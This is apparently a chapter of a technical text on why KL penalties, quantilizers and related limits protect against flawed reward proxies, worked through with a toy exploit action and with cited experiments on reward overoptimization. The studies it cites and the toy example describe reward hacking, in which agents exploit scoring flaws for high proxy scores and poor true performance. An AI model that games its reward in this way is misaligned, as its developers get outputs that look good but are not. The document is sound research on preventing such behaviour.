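An agent may know that its proxy is sometimes wrong without knowing where. It can't correct the scores, but it can work out how badly each policy might do and choose the one with the best worst case. Whether this is the KL-regularized policy depends on which errors the agent considers possible. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) treated the errors as the moves of an imaginary adversary and identified a kind of error for which the two policies are the same.

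### An adversary with a limit

The agent first chooses a policy p. The adversary sees it and subtracts a deduction d(a) from the score of each action, leaving U(a) − d(a). A negative deduction is a bonus. If deductions could be of any size, every policy would have an unlimited worst case, so the adversary has to respect a limit:

Σ p0(a) · exp(d(a)/λ) ≤ 1

Because of the weights p0(a), the adversary can lower the score of a common action less than that of a rare one. At λ = 1 in the running example, it can take at most 0.11 points off A, 2.3 off B and 6.9 off C. To get close to any of these limits, it must add large bonuses to the other two actions.

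To find the most that the adversary can take from a given policy, write S for the sum in the limit, and let q(a) = p0(a) · exp(d(a)/λ)/S, which is a probability distribution. KL(p‖q) is never negative, and expanding it gives

E_p[d] ≤ λ · KL(p‖p0) + λ · log S

The limit keeps S at or below 1, so the last term is never positive and the average deduction is at most λ · KL(p‖p0). The adversary reaches this maximum with d(a) = λ · log(p(a)/p0(a)), for which S is exactly 1. Therefore

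E_p[U] − λ · KL(p‖p0) = the lowest value of E_p[U − d] over all allowed deductions

The left side is the KL-regularized objective, so maximizing it maximizes the agent's guaranteed score. In Ortega and Lee's version, the adversary incurs an exponential penalty for its deductions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) converts that penalty into the limit above and extends the result to sequences of decisions.

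| Policy (λ = 1) | Average proxy score | Largest average deduction | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Always B | 1 | 2.31 | −1.31 |
| Always C | 3 | 6.91 | −3.91 |
| Reference policy | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| KL-regularized policy | 0.277 | 0.104 | 0.173 |

Against the KL-regularized policy, the adversary's best deductions are −0.17 for A, 0.83 for B and 2.83 for C. Subtracting them from the scores of 0, 1 and 3 leaves 0.17 for every action, so the agent is indifferent among them. Ortega and Lee prove that this indifference always holds at the solution, and they relate it to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the moves it mixes. The agent still has to mix its actions in exactly the softmax proportions, because if it chose C more often, the adversary would deduct more from C. An adversary therefore gives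 the agent a reason to randomize, which ordinary noise in the proxy does not.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any errors within the limit, whatever their source, so it can apply even though real errors do not come from an opponent who watches the agent. The errors may even have been fixed long before the agent chose its policy. Whether real errors stay within the limit is a harder question.

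The limit is plausible in one respect: it allows large overestimates only for actions that are rare under p0, which fits the distrust rationale. But it also caps the overestimate of any action at λ · log(1/p0(a)), and a flaw in a scoring program need not stay under that cap. The limit also requires the average overestimate under p0 to be zero or less, because an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. It therefore rules out any proxy that overrates the reference policy on average, even slightly.

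The running example violates both conditions. The proxy overrates C by 8 points, more than the maximum of 6.9 at λ = 1, and it overrates the reference policy by 0.008 points on average. The KL-regularized agent's average true utility is 0.142, less than the guaranteed 0.173. The inequality with log S still holds because it covers errors of every kind. For an overestimate of 8 on C alone, λ · log S is 1.38, which lowers the guarantee from 0.173 to −1.21. This bound is correct but of little use, since the reference policy already earns 0.094.

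Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary in a small grid world, where an agent gains 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A higher λ protects the agent against larger changes but lowers the score it can guarantee. At a low λ, the agent takes an almost fixed path and has little protection. A real reward function could overstate the reward for moving toward the pill, but there seems little reason to expect it to also understate the reward for moving toward the water. The adversary makes both changes because the limit on it requires each deduction to be offset by a bonus elsewhere.

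Many penalties other than KL also correspond to an adversary. In Ortega and Lee's example, an investor who subtracts a penalty for risk faces an adversary whose own penalty grows with the square of its deductions. An agent with no penalty faces an adversary that can't change anything. Brekelmans and colleagues add that the same policy can be optimal against different adversaries, depending on the penalty assumed. The duality therefore shows which beliefs about a proxy would justify a KL penalty, but it isn't evidence for those beliefs.

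### Sampling from the top share

Jessica Taylor sought a guarantee that assumes less about errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. Her proposal, the *quantilizer*, needs a trusted base policy p0. It ranks the actions by proxy score, takes the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base policy's probability, and draws one at random in proportion to p0. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer among the actions that p0 sometimes takes.

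The guarantee takes one line to prove. A quantilizer takes each action with probability at most p0(a)/q. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under p0

A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth does, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as the base policy. This bound holds no matter which actions are harmful or how large the largest harm is.

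In the running example, the top tenth contains C, with probability 0.001, and B, with probability 0.099. The quantilizer therefore takes C 1% of the time and B 99% of the time. Its average true utility is 0.94, higher than any softmax policy in the example can reach. The proxy overestimates C by 8 points, an error that averages 0.008 under p0 and 0.08 under the quantilizer, ten times as much. The quantilizer's KL divergence from p0 is log 10, or 2.3 nats. A softmax policy with the same KL divergence takes C 37% of the time and has an average true utility of −1.5.

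The example favors the quantilizer, because q = 0.1 happens to separate A from B and C exactly. At q = 0.01 the quantilizer takes the exploit 10% of the time, and at q = 0.001 it always does.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule has a better guarantee than quantilization when only the hidden cost's average under p0 is known. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as p0 does, the entire hidden cost might fall on that action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest U + λ · log p0 runs this risk. When there are very many possible actions and each is rare under p0, always choosing one makes it millions of times more likely, and Carey shows that the loss can then be arbitrarily large.

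The guarantee also requires that the proxy never underrate any action by much. Suppose that under p0 one action in a hundred has a hidden benefit of 100, and each of the others has a hidden cost of 1. The average hidden effect is slightly positive, so p0 looks safe, but a quantilizer that leaves out the beneficial action incurs a hidden cost of 1 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits are unbounded but losses are bounded, either maximizing the proxy or imitating p0 has the best guarantee. If both are unbounded, only imitation has a guarantee.

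*when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, argues that unlimited effects, good or bad, are the natural assumption for a fully autonomous general agent, because its actions could have very distant consequences. For narrower tasks, it lists conditions under which a quantilizer would help. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and the designer must have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The proxy must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify multiplying the hidden cost by 1/q.

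Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a flawed proxy. A car that was supposed to reach the top of a hill quickly was rewarded for being far to the right, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and a pinball game gave unlimited points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, reinforcement learning on the proxy produced a high proxy score but poor true performance, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a quantilizer set to the top 1% did clearly better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game. Carey's quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations, so they only approximated the base policy and its top share.

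### What a tenth of a nat can do

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. A KL budget limits only an average, which leaves room for very large changes in rare events. Suppose that the base policy causes some disaster once in a million decisions, and that the agent raises its probability to 1.2% and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.012 · log(0.012/0.000001) + 0.988 · log(0.988/0.999999) = 0.1127 − 0.0119 = 0.1008

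A KL budget of 0.1 nats allows the disaster to become almost 12,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that moves 0.1 nats from p0 has q = 0.905 and can make the disaster at most about 1.1 times as likely. The KL budget protects little better against rarer disasters. If the disaster's probability under p0 is one in a billion, 0.1 nats can still raise it to about 0.7%.

A KL-regularized agent will raise a disaster's probability from one in a million to 1.2% only if the proxy scores the disaster about 9.4λ higher than the alternatives. A proxy error that large may be unlikely for any particular output, but a language model can produce so many different texts that the proxy may still make such an error on some of them.

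### Errors with heavy tails

How likely such errors are depends on the tail of their distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. City sizes and losses in financial crashes are often modeled this way. If the proxy's overestimates under p0 are heavy-tailed, the sum S is infinite for every λ, so the inequality no longer bounds the average error.

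*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the failure is real and not an artifact of the proof. For any heavy-tailed proxy score with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average score and arbitrarily small KL divergence. The construction raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The table shows this for c = 10 and two score distributions under p0, one where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ and one where it is exp(−t).

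| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if p0's tail is 1/t³ | KL if p0's tail is exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Gaining the same 10 points takes about 10 nats of KL divergence at every threshold with the exponential tail, but almost none with the heavy tail if the threshold is high enough. If true utility is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from errors, the policies in the heavy-tail column behave like p0 nearly all the time and gain nothing in true utility, however high their proxy score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

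If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, lowering the KL weight λ raises true utility without limit. Light tails are not enough without independence, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. In the example, true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the average, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true utility. But the very highest scores almost all belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting ever higher scores brings true utility back to average.

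Heavy-tailed proxy errors can also remove a quantilizer's benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyze an agent that, like a quantilizer, draws from p0 and accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and their tail is sufficiently heavier than true utility's, the agent's average true utility approaches the base policy's as the threshold rises. In that limit the agent gains nothing from the proxy, though the 1/q bound on hidden costs still holds.

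To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for token sequences that Starling overrated found only sequences with modest scores, all of which Llama was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

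This is reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 texts gives little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true utility. Light tails and independence together would rule out overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, the agent has no incentive to account for enormous gains or losses.

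### Penalties that grow faster than KL

KL responds weakly to rare events because it contains the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies. The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², uses the ratio itself:

χ²(p‖p0) = Σ p(a)²/p0(a) − 1

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) justifies this penalty with an assumption about the proxy. Suppose that across the outputs of the reference policy, the proxy and true utility have a correlation r greater than zero. Rescale both so that under p0 they average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times true utility plus √(1−r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with true utility. Changing the policy from p0 to p can raise the average of that error by at most the square root of χ²(p‖p0). Hence

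gain in true utility ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √(1−r²) · √χ²(p‖p0))

where both gains are in standard deviations. If the expression in brackets is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy. Its penalty shrinks to nothing as the correlation approaches 1, so the weight on the penalty comes directly from the quality of the proxy, as the distrust rationale says it should.

In the running example, r is 0.70. For the KL-regularized policy at λ = 1, the formula guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.043 over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 0.048. At λ = 0.5, the proxy rises by 0.85 but the penalty is 1.40, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement, and average true utility is −0.63.

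The weakness is that somebody has to know r. A designer who checks 100 samples from p0 has a 90% chance of never seeing C. Without C, the proxy is perfect on those samples, so the estimated r is 1 and the penalty vanishes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same assumption and looks for policies that do well under the worst reward function with the given correlation.

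The table compares three ways of limiting departure from p0. Its second column applies each measure to the disaster whose probability rises from one in a million to 1.2%. The last column shows the tightest bound each measure gives on the proxy's average overestimate in the running example at λ = 1, where the actual overestimate is 0.135.

| Measure | Rare disaster | What one needs to know about errors under p0 | Bound on average overestimate |
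|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.10 | The average of their exponential | 0.31 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 144 | Their average and variance | 0.18 |
| Largest ratio p(a)/p0(a) | 12,000 | Their average, if they are never negative | 0.135 |

The less an agent knows about the proxy's errors, the stricter its measure of distance from the trusted policy has to be. Relying on KL means assuming that very large errors are extremely rare, which is among the hardest facts about a proxy to check.

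### Counting actions or places

For an agent that acts over many steps, the designer must also decide which distributions the divergence compares. The usual method compares the new and base policies' choices in each situation the agent encounters and averages the divergences. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions. At the first door, the base policy turns left 1% of the time, into a warehouse that it otherwise never enters. A new policy always turns left, then acts exactly as the base policy would in the warehouse. The two policies differ at only one decision, by 4.6 nats, so the average over all 1,000 decisions is 0.005 nats. But the robot spends nearly all its time in a place where the base policy rarely goes and where the proxy may never have been tested.

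The divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there, is about 4.6 nats. *Correlated Proxies* bases its guarantee on this comparison. In each of several simulated environments known for producing reward hacking, where an agent exploits flaws in its score, penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalizing the divergence between action choices. The chi-squared penalty often did better than KL and depended less on the exact weight.

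The difference disappears when a language model writes a single reply. The text so far is the situation, so the KL divergences for each token add up to the KL divergence between the distributions over whole replies. The difference returns when the model acts in an environment, such as a computer system, where one unusual command can lead to a long series of ordinary-looking ones. Switching to occupancy measures doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails, which Kwa and colleagues show affects KL there too.

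### A base policy that is itself a prediction

All these guarantees assume that p0 is the policy we trust. In practice, p0 is often a model trained to imitate trusted people, and its mistakes about very rare actions matter a great deal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyzes a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator cannot rule out behavior merely because it has never observed it, so it gives some probability to things the trusted person would never do.

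Suppose a person has made 10,000 decisions and never taken a certain harmful action. An imitator that uses a simple Bayesian estimate gives the action a probability of about 1 in 10,000 on the next decision. An agent can raise that probability to 1% with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the imitator. If the person's true probability is one in a trillion, the agent's divergence from the person is 0.22 nats, and if it is zero, the divergence is infinite. A small KL divergence from the imitator therefore doesn't imply a small divergence from the person. The agent also has an incentive to look for such actions, since the proxy is likely to make its largest errors on them.

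*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* instead proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person assigns to it. The paper proves that if the imitator is cautious enough, a KL penalty relative to it is at least as strong as one relative to the person. It describes this as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do".

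This remedy can require the agent to keep asking a person for help. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the pessimistic imitator assigns each action the lower probability, 0.4. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help. Any policy that never asks has a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats, from the imitator. When the hypotheses disagree more, every policy that never asks may exceed a small KL limit, so the agent has to keep asking. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that this continuing need for oversight may be a serious drawback.

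### Repairing the proxy instead

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to this whole approach in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They say that keeping a policy near its starting point can help, but that it also holds back real improvements and doesn't settle what the agent should optimize. The running example supports their objection. A KL penalty treats B and C according to how rare they are, not how reliable their scores are, and C remains the most attractive option. A budget of 2.3 nats would be enough to take B every time, but the KL-regularized agent uses it to take C 37% of the time.

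Their own method changes the reward. It considers every set of rewards whose total difference from the proxy, summed over all possible replies, is at most δ. For each policy, it finds the greatest *regret*, the gap between what the policy earns and what the best policy would earn under the same rewards. The worst case puts all of δ on a single reply that has a high proxy score but that the policy seldom gives. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In a training experiment scored by a stronger reward model, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. Two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and a version that used worst-case reward instead of worst-case regret reached 0.79.

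These results support the objection that a better objective can achieve more than a tighter limit on movement away from the reference policy. The method has no explicit KL penalty, but its best-performing version still uses KL divergence from the starting model to set the size of δ as training proceeds.

The running example also shows what a reference policy contributes. When δ = 8, the exact size of the error in C's score, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret takes C 54% of the time and averages a true utility of −2.4. As δ grows, the policy approaches an even split among all three actions, which averages −1.3. The method treats errors as equally possible for every action, and only p0 reflects that A is familiar and C is not. In real training, the model samples replies from its own current policy, so it would seldom sample C at the start, but that protection also comes from the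 reference policy.

Wang and colleagues themselves point out that optimization changes which replies the reward model has to judge. Engineers therefore have to keep repairing the reward model as the policy changes. If the engineers in the running example discovered C and corrected its score to −5, they could drop the penalty and let the agent always choose B. But they can correct only the exploits they have found, and there is a 37% chance that C never appears in 1,000 samples from p0.

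## Does it matter whether the reference policy is fixed or adapts?

A trusted base policy protects people because the proxy has no influence on it. The information-cost rationale, by contrast, gives no reason to keep the reference policy fixed. If p0 is what an agent does without deliberating, and the agent repeatedly meets the same kinds of situation, a better default saves it effort. The two rationales lead to the same formula for a given p0 but differ on where p0 should come from. In the running example, the agent takes the exploit 1.7% of the time if p0 is fixed and always if p0 adapts.

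### The cheapest default

If the agent uses one default q for every situation, the q that minimizes the average KL penalty is the agent's own average behavior, as with the inattentive commuter. The average penalty then equals the mutual-information cost. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) applies this result to agents with limited computation.

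The best policy depends on q, and the best q depends on the policy. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists published in 1972, gets around this by alternating. It starts from any default that gives every action some probability, computes the softmax policy for each situation, makes the average of those policies the new default, and repeats. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, point out that each round multiplies the weight q(a) of an action by

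f(a) = Σ P(x) · exp(β · U(x,a)) / Σ q(b) · exp(β · U(x,b))

where P(x) is the probability of situation x, the outer sum runs over situations and the inner one over actions b. The agent's objective rises with every round. An action's weight can settle in only two ways. Either f(a) reaches 1 and the weight stops changing, or f(a) stays below 1 and the weight shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose half of a help desk's customers ask about a bill and half about a fault. The desk has three replies. The billing answer scores 3 for a billing question and 0 for a fault, the repair answer scores the reverse, and a general guide scores 2 for either. With β = 1, the default starts at one third for each reply and is reset after each round to the average frequency of each reply. The guide's share of the default falls to 26% after one round, 20% after two and 1.4% after ten, and approaches zero. In the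 limit, the desk gives each customer the right specific answer 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. Its average score is 2.86 and its information cost is 0.50, for a net value of 2.36. The net value would be 2.25 if the default stayed even, and 2 if the desk always sent the guide.

At low β the result is reversed. Below β = 0.48 the desk ignores the question and sends everyone the guide, so its mutual information is zero. Above 0.48 it never sends the guide. Genewein and colleagues found the same kind of jump in a larger simulation of a shop that sees which of 13 items a customer has bought and recommends another. The ideal companion item scores 3, the best-seller in the same category 2.2, and the best-seller in a wider category 1.6. At β = 1.3 the system recommends category best-sellers for all but three of the items. As β rises, the set of recommendations stays the same over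 a range of values, then abruptly changes to a more specific set.

### Only one situation

Now suppose the agent faces a single situation, the choice among A, B and C in the running example. Its behavior in that situation is also its average behavior, so the mutual information is zero for every policy and there is no penalty. The agent maximizes the proxy and always takes the exploit, for a proxy score of 3 and a true utility of −5. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 makes no difference, because λ multiplies zero. If p0 stays fixed instead, the agent takes C 1.7% of the time at λ = 1 and 0.1% at λ = 1,000.

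The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reaches the same end point. With one situation, each round multiplies the odds of C over A by exp(3β), so a higher temperature only increases the number of rounds needed. Leibfried and Braun (2016) state the general result for an agent with no computational resources in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*. The agent follows its reference policy if that policy is fixed, but if the reference is its own average behavior, it takes the action with the highest average score in every situation.

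This is the right answer under the information-cost rationale, because someone who always does the same thing doesn't need to know anything about the day's circumstances and so processes no information about them. The distrust rationale doesn't justify it for C, whose score is just as wrong when C is habitual. In the adversarial reading of the penalty, the adversary can lower an action's score by at most λ · log(1/q(a)), which falls to zero as q(a) approaches 1. An agent with an adapted reference therefore behaves as if the proxy could not overrate the action it takes most often.

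With an adaptive reference policy, adding more situations restores a penalty, but for the wrong exploits. Suppose an agent faces a thousand equally likely situations, each with its own exploit. If it always picks the matching exploit, its penalty is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, the same as for always taking C under the fixed p0. If one exploit works in all thousand situations, using it every time incurs no penalty. Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that overrates long answers is of the second kind, since a model can write at length whatever the question.

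The formula counts the processing needed to fit an action to the situation, but not the processing needed to find the default. Leibfried and Braun note that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to store the whole policy and score every action in every situation, which is infeasible when there are many actions or situations. A fixed reference therefore better describes someone new to a task, and an adapted one better describes someone who has had years to learn which actions usually work well.

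### Free habits and missing actions

People do seem to have defaults of this kind. In Lai and Gershman's key-pressing experiments, people whose choices depended less on the image tended to rely more on their habitual keys, although the correlation across individuals was weak (r = −0.18). *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model of habit in which a default policy learns to imitate the agent's deliberate policy. The default is trained to reduce the mismatch between the two, so reward affects it only through the deliberate policy, and a behavior comes to require less information processing because it is frequent.

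Rare behavior can disappear altogether. Matějka and McKay show that an inattentive chooser never takes an action that another action beats in every state. Caplin and colleagues show that even an action that is best in some states may never be chosen. Suppose exactly one of three products is good, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the good one is worth 0.69λ more than the others. In their solution, the shopper chooses the first 87.5% of the time, the second 12.5% of the time and the third never.

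A safe option can also stop being chosen. In another of their examples, a consumer chooses between a safe product of known value and several risky ones. She may buy the safe product when information costs are very high, because choosing it takes no thought, and when they are very low, because she can then detect that all the risky ones are bad. At intermediate costs, she never buys it. An observer who watched her as information costs fell might mistakenly conclude that she had learned the safe product was poor.

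Once an action's weight is exactly zero, the algorithm cannot bring it back, because every later round multiplies that zero. If the help desk began receiving complaints that only the general guide could answer, a desk that had adapted to β = 1 would never send it. A fixed p0 that includes the guide keeps it available.

### What learned references gain

Reinforcement-learning researchers have used adapted references for their practical benefits. Soft Q-learning trains an agent to estimate the long-run value of each action and to choose by softmax, with an even reference over actions. An even reference wastes effort if some actions are rarely useful. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) replaces it with a running average of the agent's own policy. After each step, the new reference is a weighted average of the old one and the current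 choice probabilities.

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared their agent, which learns its reference policy, with soft Q-learning and with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method without the penalty, on 19 Atari games. After 50 million steps, their agent's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. It also matched soft Q-learning's final score in about half as many steps. Judged by each method's best snapshot, their agent scored highest in 11 games, soft Q-learning in 5 and DQN in 3. In Alien, their agent scored less than half of what DQN did. Part of the benefit might have come from exploration, since the agent also drew its exploratory moves from the learned reference. But when they gave soft Q-learning the same exploration in eight games, it improved only slightly.

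They also note that the method can fail when an action is useful only once in a task and usually brings a penalty. The learned reference may give that action so little probability that the agent never tries it. They suggest mixing some uniform exploration back in.

Later work applies the idea of an adaptive reference in other settings. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) reports improvements in Ant, a simulated walking robot, over soft actor-critic, a leading method with an implicit fixed reference. The learning rule in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to log(p(a|x)/q(a)) from each reward, then shifts q toward the action just taken. Leibfried and Braun used a related penalty in neural networks, for each unit's departure from its average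 firing rate, and found that it prevented overfitting on images of handwritten digits.

These results support adapting the reference policy to learn faster when the score measures what the designers want. The experimenters wanted the agent to raise its Atari score, so none of the 19 games could show the harm that C does.

### Moving the anchor during training

Language-model developers also change the reference, but in a different way. Many use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and builds the KL constraint of RLHF into its loss. Standard DPO measures departure from a fixed starting model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes iterative DPO, in which the model from each round becomes the reference for the next.

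If the scores stay the same, a first stage at inverse temperature β gives probabilities proportional to p0 · exp(βU). The second stage uses those probabilities as its reference, so its probabilities are proportional to p0 · exp(2βU), and after n stages they are proportional to p0 · exp(nβU). The table shows five stages of the running example at λ = 1.

| Stage | Share of the exploit C | KL from the previous stage | KL from the original p0 | Average true utility |
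|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 0.42 | 1.20 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 73.7% | 0.71 | 4.78 | −3.51 |
| 4 | 96.3% | 0.19 | 6.55 | −4.78 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 6.85 | −4.97 |

Each of the five stages moves the policy by at most 0.71 nats, for a total of 1.4, but the final policy is 6.85 nats from the initial one. KL divergences along a path do not add up to the divergence between its ends. Each new stage measures the policy against a reference that already chooses C more often, so the KL penalty for choosing C keeps falling.

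A strict budget does not prevent this. Suppose each stage is capped at 0.104 nats, the amount the agent uses in a single stage at λ = 1. By the seventh stage it takes C 97% of the time, and in the eighth it can always take C without reaching the cap. A quantilizer is no safer, because its bounds multiply from stage to stage. Three rounds of sampling from the top tenth raise the share of C from 0.1% to 1%, then 10%, then 100%.

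Other developers update the reference gradually. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced TR-DPO, which either copies the current model into the reference at fixed intervals or merges a fraction α of the current model's parameters into it. If the parameters of the agent in the running example are the logarithms of its three probabilities, merging with α = 0.1 raises the effective β by a tenth at each update. This moving average slows the drift but does not limit it. Ten updates at λ = 1 produce the policy in the second row of the table, and thirty produce the one in the fourth.

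These moving references differ from the one that the information-cost rationale recommends. The help desk had one default for all its customers, so it kept using 0.50 nats to tell their questions apart and kept making some mistakes. A previous-stage language model supplies a separate reference for every prompt. Each prompt is then a case of the one-situation experiment, and over enough stages the model moves toward the top-scoring reply to each. One could defend this as storing finished work, since a model that has learned which reply scores best does not have to search for it again. On that view it is natural for the penalty to fade with practice, but a fading penalty does not protect against a wrong score.

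### The case for letting it move

Engineers move the reference partly to avoid what *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a "stale reference model". As training improves a model, the penalty for departing from the starting point grows until it dominates the loss and blocks further progress. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a direct comparison in which a moving reference outperformed a fixed one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits TR-DPO with allowing "safe and continuous policy deviation while avoiding overoptimization", but also reports evidence that a model without any KL anchor tends to degenerate.

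The running example supports the engineers when the scores are correct. With C's score lowered to its true value of −5, a single stage at λ = 1 with a fixed p0 chooses B only 23% of the time, while five stages with a moving reference choose it 94% of the time. The engineers' case also holds when the task changes, because a reference trained on last year's questions penalizes every good answer to a new kind of question. That penalty does not come from distrust of the proxy.

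But a trusted base policy that is working as intended can also be called "stale" and also "blocks further progress". A KL penalty limits improvements and exploits alike, so a change that lets training go further allows more of both. The small divergences at each stage support the claim that a moving reference avoids overoptimization, but only within a stage. Across stages, however, *TPMM-DPO* warns that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, making it the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective, and successive rounds may amplify it.

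A developer who moves the reference can no longer rely on p0 as before and must rely on something else. One option is the proxy, which must then be right about outputs that become common only late in training and that its designers may never have seen. The other is to check each stage's model before it becomes a reference. This has an advantage over inspecting p0 alone, because a moderate stage makes exploits common enough to find before they dominate. A hundred samples from the original p0 have a 10% chance of containing C, compared with 82% for a hundred samples from the first stage. An inspector who finds C can correct C's score and continue.

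That depends on the inspector recognizing C as harmful, since a flaw that fools the proxy may fool a person too, and on drawing enough samples to catch flaws rarer than C. As a further safeguard, a developer can keep a copy of the original model and measure the total divergence from it at every stage, which would have exposed the drift in the table by the third stage at the latest. The total doesn't by itself show whether the model moved toward B or C, but always taking B needs only 2.3 nats, so the 4.78 nats in this example could not have come from B alone.

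## Does the best KL budget follow the quality of the proxy?

A developer who keeps the reference policy fixed must still decide how many nats the agent may move away from it. The best budget should grow as the proxy improves if the reason for the KL penalty is distrust of the proxy, or as the agent gains capacity if the reason is information-processing costs. Researchers can test this by varying either proxy quality or capacity while holding the other fixed, but they also need a way to measure true utility.

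### A judge that stands in for people

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of hundreds of training runs, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its score, called the gold reward, counts as the truth within the experiment. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters to optimize each proxy's score, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning (RL), and scored the results with the gold model.

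One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the reply with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top reply was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Results on single questions are erratic, and this one also shows that the gold model's scores are imperfect. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of samples grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

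### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score is a simple function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The function is different for RL and best-of-n. The initial policy scores zero, and the coefficients α and β are fitted (this β is not an inverse temperature).

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d · (α − β · d) | d · (α − β · log d) |
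| KL divergence at the peak, K* | (α/2β)² | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
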